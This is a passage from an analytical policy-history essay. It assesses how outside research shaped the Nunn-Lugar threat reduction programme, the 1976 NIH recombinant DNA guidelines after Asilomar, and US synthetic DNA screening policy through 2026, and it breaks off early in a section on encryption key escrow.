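The Senate also passed a separate measure on food and medicine by 87 votes to 7, which weakens the case for giving the study most of the credit. The margin was slightly wider than for the weapons money, even though food and medicine were the part of the first plan that looked most like charity. Carter's findings about nuclear control could not have persuaded many senators to send food. They may have helped indirectly, because the senators at the breakfast agreed on both sums together, but the Senate seems to have become friendlier to Soviet aid in general.

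The best rival explanation is that Soviet visitors persuaded Congress. Four of them, including Mikhailov and Kokoshin, came to Washington that autumn to ask for help. Mikhailov told senators that his country had neither the money nor the facilities to store and dismantle the weapons it had promised to destroy. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 dissertation Soskis quotes at length, argues that an epistemic community of Americans and Soviets persuaded Congress, and that the Soviet members did the most to convey the urgency. Lugar also credited warnings from Russian leaders.

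Accounts disagree about whether the Soviet briefings came before or after the first plan collapsed. Newman places them in the days after, which would make them as good an explanation for the reversal as Carter's. Kutchesfahani dates Mikhailov's presentation to about 24 October. If that is correct, senators had already heard the most frightening witness available when the first plan failed three weeks later, so the Soviet visitors were not enough on their own to persuade them.

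Others in Washington were also working on the problem. *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* (Spring, 1991), a Heritage Foundation paper from mid-September, accepted that worry about the weapons was legitimate but objected to leaders using it to justify propping up the central Soviet government. A Pentagon draft dated 8 November, held by the National Security Archive, outlined possible talks with Moscow on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, which Bush had proposed in September. Without legislation, these talks would probably have gone ahead with much less money. In the week of the breakfast, a White House spokesman said the administration needed no further authority or aid for the Soviets that year.

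The law provided for the transport, storage and destruction of weapons, but Nunn-Aspin had already done so before Carter briefed anyone, so the wording doesn't support the case for Harvard's influence either. Soskis left open how much of the study went into the bill. A former member of Carter's staff told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not gone to the meeting to promote a particular programme, and that Nunn was looking for policy tools and found several appealing ideas in the project. In 2017 Nunn traced the bill to work he did with his staff on the plane home from Moscow, and did not mention the Harvard study.

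The best evidence that Carter's study influenced Congress comes from Nunn and Lugar's earlier account. They wrote that "once acquainted with Carter's analysis", their colleagues agreed that hostility to Soviet aid mattered much less than the danger. They wrote this nearer the events, but Carter was by then closely involved in their programme, and they had good reason to be generous to him. Newman found it unclear how much the study influenced Congress as a whole, but thought it probably won over some undecided members.

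Nunn mostly used the study to support a position he already held, which Weiss calls symbolic use. The study probably helped change the minds of some senators at the breakfast, but the final vote was too lopsided for any single group of converts to have decided it. Nunn and Lugar were short of time, because Congress was about to leave for the year and a few determined opponents could have delayed the bill until then. A finished study by an outside expert made it easier for senators of both parties to commit themselves within days. Without it, Congress would most likely have passed a similar law in 1992.

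### What the money did

The programme's first year makes doubtful Soskis's suggestion that those months could have determined whether nuclear material was secured. The president had to certify that each country met six conditions, and diplomats then had to negotiate a general agreement before they could settle any particular project. The United States and Russia signed their first agreements, for items such as protective blankets and storage containers, in June 1992. By then Russia had reportedly removed all the short-range nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus on its own. Of the $800 million that Congress authorised for the first two years, $330 million expired before the Pentagon could use it.

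Some of the delay came from bargains that had made the law popular. Congress wanted the programme to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and American firms got about 95% of the work. This helped win over legislators who cared little about Soviet warheads, but it slowed the programme down. The Pentagon also had to find the money in its existing budget, which its officials resented. Aspin said that the Bush administration "didn't want to spend the money" because the programme had not been its idea.

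If Congress had waited until the spring of 1992 to pass the law, the first equipment might therefore have arrived only a little later. But passing it in 1991 at least gave American negotiators something to offer when they went to Moscow in January 1992.

The results improved greatly over the following years. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* reported that by April 1997 more than 3,300 long-range warheads had gone from the three countries to Russia, and that the programme had helped to eliminate 150 missile silos and 35 bombers. In 1994 American officials also flew more than 600 kilograms of poorly guarded, highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. By December 2009 Lugar counted 7,514 warheads deactivated, and 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines destroyed.

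The warhead figure somewhat overstates the programme's effect. Newman found that during the first five years Russian officials neither needed nor wanted American help dismantling warheads, so the money went towards work on missiles, silos, transport and storage. Arms control treaties also required Russia to destroy many of its launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's article, the programme sped up Russia's compliance with the main treaty by as much as two years, a more modest effect than the totals suggest.

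The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted Congress to end the funding. In a March 1996 paper, it argued that the programme had achieved very little and had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy. It also argued that American aid eased the Russian army's budget problems, leaving Russia more money to spend on new weapons and the war in Chechnya.

The first complaint, that the programme had done very little, was fair about the early years but soon became outdated, since the last warheads left Belarus within months. The second, that the aid freed Russian money for other uses, is harder to dismiss because money is interchangeable. But aid for destroying missiles only frees Russian money if Russia would otherwise have paid to destroy them itself, and the Arms Control Association's article replied that this was far from clear for a government so short of cash. The two complaints also conflict,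 because a programme that had done very little could not have freed much money. Both still found support in Congress. In 1996 the House came within 18 votes of attaching conditions that Russia could not have met, and a year later supporters overturned another hostile amendment only by forcing a second vote.

### The researchers take over

When Bill Clinton took office as president in January 1993, Aspin became defence secretary, and Perry succeeded him a year later. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for carrying out the programme. His assistant at Harvard, Laura Holgate, later ran it from a senior Pentagon post, and Jane Wales, who had overseen Carter's funding at Carnegie, joined the National Security Council staff.

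The researchers' arrival in government may have mattered more than the briefing. The programme received its own line in the defence budget, and Nunn told Budjeryn that it gained momentum only after Clinton's election, when Perry took a personal interest. Researchers who had spent years working on cooperation with Moscow had replaced officials who never wanted the money, and were now spending it. They still could not carry out all their plans, because Russia refused to let outsiders near its warheads. That ruled out much of the five-stage scheme Carter had published in January 1992, in which Americans would help plan everything from tagging the weapons to dismantling them.

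The same career moves make the study's influence harder to judge, because much of the testimony about it comes from Carter, Perry, their colleagues and the foundation that paid them. These witnesses are not independent of one another. In 2016, for example, Carter, by then defence secretary, gave Holgate and Wales awards, which they may well have earned, for their part in the programme.

Congress kept funding the programme, and the Pentagon's share was $300 million to $400 million a year from 1992 to 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The programme later expanded to biological and chemical dangers in other countries, and it now supports work in more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia is no longer a partner. It let the 1992 agreement expire in June 2013, accepted a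 narrower replacement, and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with Washington. Nunn thought the United States had acted as the senior partner for too long and should have noticed sooner how much Russia disliked having to ask for help.

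## Rules for recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974, molecular biologists worried about recombinant DNA published an appeal for restrictions on their own experiments, whereas Wohlstetter and Carter advised governments about other people's weapons. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency and the main funder of such work, issued rules that followed much of what the biologists had proposed.

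Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and splicing the pieces together. They then insert it into a living cell, which copies the new DNA as it multiplies. At the time, they usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists worried that the bacteria might carry a gene for antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour virus, out of a laboratory and spread it.

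### The Berg letter

In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger of recombinant DNA research. The following April Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to discuss the request. The group had new reason to worry because researchers had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had copied it. The same method would probably work with dangerous genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* treats this experiment as the catalyst for what followed.

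The group's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* with eleven signatures and became known as the Berg letter. Its signers asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signers also asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

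In 1974, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, while admitting that the concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". But several of the scientists who signed it, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done the pioneering experiments, so they were giving up work they might well have done themselves. Although many scientists protested, everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

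### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Most were molecular biologists, but a few were lawyers, journalists or officials. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that fear of the dangers had prompted the meeting, but participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. The historian of science Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Watson heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

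The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk, from minimal to high. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind air locks and showering on the way out at the highest.

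Walls and air locks can fail, so the organisers put more weight on biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. To carry foreign DNA into the bacteria, they would use vectors (small pieces of DNA or viruses) that could not survive outside it either. The organisers considered a few experiments too dangerous to do yet. The standards would start strict and change as scientists learned more.

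### One experiment under the rules

An NIH committee turned these principles into detailed guidelines, debating three versions and settling on one in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's new director, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that when he first encountered the subject, he had barely heard of restriction enzymes, the proteins that cut DNA. Haas expected experts to have the most influence over officials who, like him, knew little about the subject.

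Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, explained the result in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* received one grade for the laboratory, from P1 to P4, and another for the bacterium and its vector, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain, which does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 meant a weakened version that had almost no chance of passing on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant that tests in animals had confirmed this.

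Suppose a biologist wants to study a chicken gene. The quickest method, called a shotgun experiment, is to break up all the chicken's DNA and insert the fragments into *E. coli*. Nobody knows what is on each fragment, and one might carry a dormant virus. The guidelines therefore require a P3 laboratory, which has lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air flows in and not out, and an EK2 host, which is a weakened bacterium that the NIH director has certified.

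If the biologist first purifies the gene to at least 99% and shows that the sample contains no harmful genes, either the P or the EK grade can drop by one step, to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1. The biologist could also do the shotgun experiment under the full precautions, then pick out the bacteria that carry the right fragment and study them thoroughly. If they prove harmless, later work with them needs only P2 and EK1.

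Comparing the two documents shows how much of the scientists' statement survived.

| Experiment with *E. coli* | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Random fragments of chicken DNA | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened bacterium | P3 and EK2 |
| Random fragments of adult monkey DNA | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened bacterium | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Random fragments of adult frog DNA | Low-risk laboratory, safest bacterium available | P2 and EK2 |
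| Gene for botulinum toxin | Not yet | Not yet |
| More than 10 litres of culture that makes a harmful product | Not yet | Not yet, unless the committee makes an exception |

The 10-litre limit is so specific that its appearance in both documents is hard to explain by coincidence. Both also ruled out DNA from the same three classes of dangerous microbes. The NIH added restrictions of its own, including a ban on releasing modified organisms into the environment, and in its announcement described the guidelines as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (National Institutes of Health, 1976). In practice, the monkey experiment could go ahead only in one of the few P4 laboratories, because by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 bacterium for approval.

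This is clearly instrumental use, although the people giving the advice and the people taking it overlapped. The NIH helped pay for the conference and employed Singer, and David Hogness signed the Berg letter and then sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. The advice the NIH adopted also consisted more of expert judgements than of findings, because there were hardly any data on the hazards.

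The Asilomar conference was probably less decisive than its fame suggests. The Berg letter had asked the NIH for guidelines seven months earlier. The historian Susan Wright, in an email that Biosafety Now's *spineless again* reproduces, describes Asilomar as a political event designed to support an existing decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. A British working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and Singer judged Britain's independently developed rules to be similar to the American ones. The NIH would therefore probably have issued guidelines without the conference, though scientists might have been less willing to accept them. The same argument is weaker for the letter, because it came before both countries' rules.

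### Rules attached to grants

The NIH needed no new law because its director already had the authority to set guidelines for researchers the agency supported. The director did not have to hold a hearing either, but Fredrickson held one in February 1976 because he expected critics to challenge whatever he decided.

The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. Anyone applying for money to work with recombinant DNA had to estimate the hazard, describe the precautions and certify that suitable facilities existed. The scientists who reviewed the application's quality also checked the hazard estimate. Universities had to set up committees to inspect the laboratories. Researchers who ignored these requirements risked losing their grants, which was enough to deter most academic biologists. The NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. By January 1977, the National Science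 Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had applied them to their own grantees.

It also helped that the scientists who had to obey the rules had asked for them. But Fredrickson wrote that by the spring of 1976 the promises made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists", and that local opponents might win bans if there were no national standard. He therefore issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement that federal law seemed to require. The final statement came out sixteen months later, after opponents had sued. In one of two lawsuits, a court accepted the statement and refused to stop the work.

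### Companies and Cambridge

The first guidelines were a condition of NIH grants and applied only to research that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so private companies without grants could ignore them. Most companies seem to have complied anyway, but they could have stopped at any time. DNA suppliers' later voluntary screening of orders and AI developers' voluntary commitments have the same weakness.

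In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Several would have covered companies, but none passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that Congress was divided over whether to regulate scientists strictly, trust them or leave the matter to local governments. At the end of 1978, the health secretary told regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private laboratories. This seems to have been only a partial substitute for a law, since the Congressional Research Service still described a gap in 1982.

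In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on recombinant DNA research without waiting for Congress to act. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with the university, called the hearings. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), he asked why such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than the NIH's.

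Local rules turned out to be useful to industry around Boston, though Fredrickson had feared they would divide the country into incompatible jurisdictions. Biotechnology companies, which the federal guidelines did not bind, found it safer to invest in a town with settled rules than in one where a protest might start at any time. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had passed their own regulations, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules evidently did not drive companies away, though other things also attracted them, including Harvard and MIT.

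### What the biologists left out

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that the NIH could not fairly regulate research it was paying for. Later critics have focused more on which questions the scientists chose to address. Wright argues that the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. Some of these omissions look bad in hindsight. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the patent bid had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

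In the 1960s prominent biologists speculated about cloning people and redesigning human heredity, and the public discussed these larger questions too. Brandt (2025) argues in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* that Asilomar narrowed this debate to laboratory safety and research rules.

Narrowing the question was probably necessary to get a decision so quickly. The NIH could specify the air pressure in a laboratory, but it had no comparable power over Soviet weapons or the future of human heredity. RAND's basing study also benefited from a narrower question, because it took the Air Force's bombers as given. Even the Cambridge board, whose members had no careers at stake, excluded the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering from its review. The critics have a stronger case when they say that scientists chose the question with their own freedom in mind. According to Cobb, participants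 accepted restrictions because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones.

### Loosening the rules

The strongest argument for the guidelines is that the NIH could relax them without asking Congress. The biologists had promised to revise their standards as evidence came in, and the evidence was reassuring. In January 1979 the NIH exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions for others. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated" and the outcome a remarkable success. The absence of accidents under strict rules could have meant either that the rules worked or that there was little danger. No epidemic followed once the NIH relaxed the rules, which suggests the danger was small.

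Revision was slower than this defence implies. Fredrickson admitted that the guidelines needed changing within six months, but changing them took thirty. He had included no procedure for amending them, and every change attracted hearings and objections. He also regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. So the narrow choice of experts made the rules worse even on laboratory safety, by making them too strict. A statute would probably have been even harder to loosen.

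The rules have lasted. Institutions that take NIH money must still follow the guidelines, which now cover synthetic DNA as well.

### Asilomar at fifty

Assessments published around the anniversary in 2025 were less flattering. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which protected their autonomy for a while but eventually led to distrust. The uproar in Cambridge partly supports this, since it broke out just as the NIH was finishing its rules. But Scheffler's history suggests that the distrust eased where residents got a say.

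Self-restraint by scientists has also worked less well since then. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, contrasts the 1974 pause with calls from 2015 onwards for a moratorium on editing the genes of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, including weapons, AI and synthetic cells. The group was far more varied than in 1975 and included activists, artists and Indigenous representatives. They produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists of 1975 had committed themselves to a course of action, which the NIH could then turn into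 rules for everyone it funded. The entreaties are mostly requests for other people to act, so they give a regulator no commitment to build on.

That is a real difference, but the scientists of 1975 also had an easier task. They were dealing with one technique, most of its users depended on government grants, and the scientists had already asked a particular official to write the rules. Cobb, who attended the 2025 meeting, defends the entreaties as beginnings. Some, such as those on synthetic cells and the release of modified organisms, are detailed enough for a regulator to start from.

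## Screening orders for synthetic DNA, 2007 to 2026

The biologists at Asilomar had to extract DNA from living things, but today a laboratory can enter a sequence on a company's website, and the company will make the DNA from chemicals and ship it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone could also order DNA from a dangerous virus. A careful company therefore screens every order. Staff check who the customer is, and software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If something looks wrong, an expert follows up, and the company may refuse the order or contact the FBI.

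In 2004, a scientist proposed screening every order for synthetic DNA, and several large manufacturers soon took up the idea. But the US government had no screening policy with real penalties until November 2026, and that policy covers only federally funded research.

### Seventeen options

In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church made one of the first proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Two years earlier, researchers had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a small piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible. That summer seven manufacturers formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible rules. In December the National Science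 Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening and said researchers should spend federal money only with companies that met them.

*Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007), the best-known study of the problem, came out ten months later and set out 17 options for governing the technology. Michele Garfinkel and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, wrote it with Drew Endy of MIT and Gerald Epstein of a Washington think tank. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the work, which took 20 months and involved 14 other experts and three workshops.

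The options applied to three groups:

- Companies that sell DNA could have to use approved screening software, keep records of orders, or sell only to people whose institution's biosafety officer had vouched for them.
- Owners of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, could have to register them or obtain a licence.
- Universities could teach students about the risks, and their biosafety committees could review risky experiments.

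The authors gave each option ten ratings. Six covered how well it would prevent, and help people respond to, deliberate misuse, laboratory accidents and environmental harm. The other four covered its cost, its effect on research, whether it could work without further study and whether it would promote useful applications. A licence for every benchtop machine, for example, might prevent more misuse than a simple register but would also burden more laboratories. The ratings were circles, with darker ones for better performance, but they didn't show how much better one option was than another, so readers could not add them up to find the best option.

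*Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance* deliberately made no recommendations. Its authors thought the choice depended on a policymaker's values and tolerance for risk, so they offered sample policy packages ranging from modest to aggressive. They did rank rules for companies selling gene-length DNA among the top priorities for preventing misuse. They also rejected calls for "another Asilomar", because an agreement among scientists to restrain themselves would not stop a bioterrorist.

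The biotechnology industry's trade body applauded the report, according to LabMedica's *Report Formulates Strategies to Ensure Responsible Use of Synthetic Biology* (2007). Civil society groups insisted in Mongabay's *Civil society organizations respond to report on synthetic biology governance* (2007) that oversight should be mandatory. Several of the report's 17 options were mandatory, but the report did not choose among them, which made it easy to both praise and ignore.

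### From request to requirement

Over the next two decades, governments mostly asked companies to screen. The table separates advice, requests and requirements.

| Date | Step | Status | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | US biosecurity board's report | Recommended | Manufacturers and federally funded researchers |
| November 2009 | Industry protocol | Promised | Members of the industry consortium |
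| October 2010 | US health department guidance | Requested | Sellers of double-stranded DNA |
| October 2023 | Revised US guidance | Requested | Sellers, buyers and equipment makers |
| April 2024 | White House framework | Required from April 2025, but withdrawn that May | Federally funded researchers |
| October 2024 | British guidance | Requested | Sellers and buyers |
| December 2025 | EU Biotech Act | Proposed requirement | All sellers in the EU |
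| January 2026 | US Senate bill | Proposed requirement | All sellers in the United States |
| November 2026 | US national policy | Required, in stages until October 2027 | Federally funded researchers |

A federal working group met in June 2007 to respond to the biosecurity board. It preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update as the science changed and would not require a new regulatory system. On 19 November 2009, five large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced a common screening protocol. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance eight days later.

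The final guidance of 2010 asked sellers to verify customers, screen orders for pathogens and toxins already controlled by law, and keep records for eight years. Existing laws made it illegal to supply certain sequences to unauthorised customers, but none required a company to screen. In a 2015 study that Friedman co-wrote, the Venter Institute found that most companies were following the guidance and pointed out that the government could strengthen compliance by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened.

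President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the White House science office to write a screening framework and funding agencies to enforce it. The framework was the first federal screening requirement, but sellers only had to attest that they complied. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which put the framework in doubt before its planned start on 26 April. On 5 May he signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and 180 days to propose ways to cover research done without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts such research at an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens.

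Officials missed the 90-day deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and his co-authors heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied to them.

The policy that finally appeared on 5 November 2026 is much stricter than the 2024 framework. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which will also test how well the suppliers screen. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

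According to NTI, the policy's main weaknesses are that it does not cover privately funded buyers and that a later president can change it. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole American market, but neither had passed by mid-November 2026.

Britain has only voluntary guidance. The European Commission's proposal would go further than the American policy by covering every seller in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027.

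### Why it stayed voluntary

No agency was clearly responsible for DNA sellers. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture regulate dangerous pathogens, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the FBI receives reports of suspicious orders. HHS wrote the screening guidance but did not enforce it. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argued that Congress needed to give agencies clearer authority over buyers who do not receive federal funding.

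The government had the authority to require screening through its grants long before it did so. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had attached rules for recombinant DNA to its grants in 1976 without a new law, and the biosecurity board proposed the same method for screening in 2006. NIH still provides most federal funding for life sciences research, so it could have reached much of the market by itself. Lack of interest seems to explain the delay better than lack of authority. HHS promised in 2010 to review its guidance regularly, but did not begin a serious review until 2018. That review soon lapsed and restarted in August 2020.

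Relying on guidance that officials could revise was easier to justify in the early years, when there was no agreed list of dangerous sequences beyond those from pathogens already under legal control. A 2010 National Academies study found that scientists could not yet reliably tell from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. That uncertainty is a weaker explanation for waiting until 2024 to require even basic checks.

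Screening added to the costs of the companies that did it. Software can compare sequences cheaply, but experts have to investigate doubtful matches, and their time became a larger share of costs as the price of DNA fell. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a faster, automated system without expert review. Critics thought it less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. A company could still undercut its competitors by not screening.

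This gave careful companies a commercial reason to want a law. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), based partly on interviews with manufacturers, reports that many favour mandatory screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily and might use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Free screening software reduces that danger, although companies must still pay for the experts.

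Some companies did resist. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required manufacturers to obtain certification. The state's technology trade group opposed it, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. No federal regulation existed then, so in practice the argument favoured leaving screening voluntary. California passed a milder law in 2022 that required its state university system to write guidance on buying from companies with safeguards.

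Finally, no disaster forced officials to act. Epstein and colleagues' history records no attack with ordered DNA. The alarms it describes came from a newspaper story and several worrying experiments, in which a journalist and scientists showed what was possible. Advocates of screening therefore had less to point to than Nunn and Lugar, who could cite a coup and a disintegrating nuclear power.

The experts also disagreed about the danger. Some thought that making a pathogen required practical skills that a novice could not get from a published sequence, and others thought screening requirements were largely symbolic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University who supported screening, welcomed the voluntary guidance in 2010 and urged officials to resist calls for stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified for the Maryland bill. Since a specialist who favored screening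 took a decade to support a mandate, it is not surprising that officials with other problems took as long.

### What AI changed

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. They explain the increase with Kingdon's three streams: AI and the pandemic were the problems, existing screening protocols were the remedy, and support from both parties and industry was the politics. The count exaggerates the growth because it includes letters, announcements and bills that never passed. Their explanation still fits the record fairly well, since screening protocols had been available for almost twenty years before the White House adopted them.

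The revised HHS guidance would probably have been much the same without any concern about AI. Officials restarted the review in 2020 and published a full draft in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

The step from guidance to a funding condition, by contrast, came directly from the AI order. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. The reasoning was that an AI system might help someone design a dangerous organism, but that person would still need physical DNA. Officials who wanted to do something about AI and biology found a developed proposal that most of the industry already accepted.

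The framework was also vulnerable because it depended on the AI order. When Trump revoked that order, screening lost its legal basis, as did policies unrelated to DNA. AI seems to have brought the funding condition forward by some years, but screening survived because it also had support outside the AI debate. Trump's May 2025 order concerned the safety of biological research, and the November 2026 policy rests on that order.

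AI companies have since joined the campaign for a law. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with DNA manufacturers and security experts, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. The executives may well be worried about biological weapons, and a screening law probably also appeals to them because its main duties would fall on companies that sell DNA rather than AI.

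### How much credit the 2007 report deserves

The chronology counts against any claim that the 2007 report caused the 2010 guidance, because the federal working group began four months before the report came out. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, traces the guidance to the biosecurity board's 2006 report. Garfinkel and colleagues themselves credited Church, the board and others with proposing that companies screen orders. Officials also did not copy the 2007 report's only obvious number, a possible minimum screening length of 500 base pairs (the unit of DNA length). The draft guidance used 200.

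Epstein helped write both the 2007 report and the 2026 history, so he had reason to make the report sound important. But in the history, he and his colleagues describe it only briefly, as one of many places where people discussed these ideas. Because Epstein is being modest about his own work, this account is better evidence than the usual recollections of influence.

The later policies resemble the report. The 2010 guidance addressed only sellers of DNA. The 2023 revision also covered users and benchtop machines, as the report had, but it addressed the machines' manufacturers, whereas the report had addressed their owners. The 2026 policy's verified software is close to the first of the report's 17 options, approved software for screening orders. But sellers, machines and users are the obvious places to intervene, and Church had suggested licensing machines in 2004. Officials also did not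 adopt some of the report's more distinctive ideas. The report had suggested that biosafety officers verify customers, but officials made suppliers responsible. Benchtop machines must now refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised, but their owners need no licence.

The report therefore had a small and mostly conceptual influence. It gave officials a careful comparison of remedies that others had already proposed, and policy would probably have developed in much the same way without it. Its authors may have had more influence by continuing to work on the subject. Friedman's 2015 study argued for a funding condition, and Epstein and colleagues see its recommendations in both the Maryland and California bills. The biosecurity board had argued for the condition first, but Friedman and his co-author did so again when federal officials were neglecting the subject.

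In November 2026, Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Endy also worried that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, so Congress could weaken the policy without voting against screening.

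## Encryption and government access to messages, 1993 to 2026

The best-known outside research on encryption gave governments reasons not to adopt a rule, whereas supporters of DNA screening spent about twenty years asking for one. During the 1990s the US government wanted to be able to read encrypted messages when a court allowed it, and researchers explained what could go wrong. The government had given up by 2000, but companies, foreign governments and judges had also obstructed it.

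### Keys, escrow and exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Breaking a 40-bit key took three and a half hours in January 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history of the debate in Congress. At that speed a 56-bit key would take about 26 years, but in July 1998 a digital-rights group showed that it could break one for less than $250,000.

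Key escrow means a third party holds a copy of the encryption key. If the police intercept an encrypted call and have a court order, they can get the key from the third party. Officials later preferred the term "key recovery".

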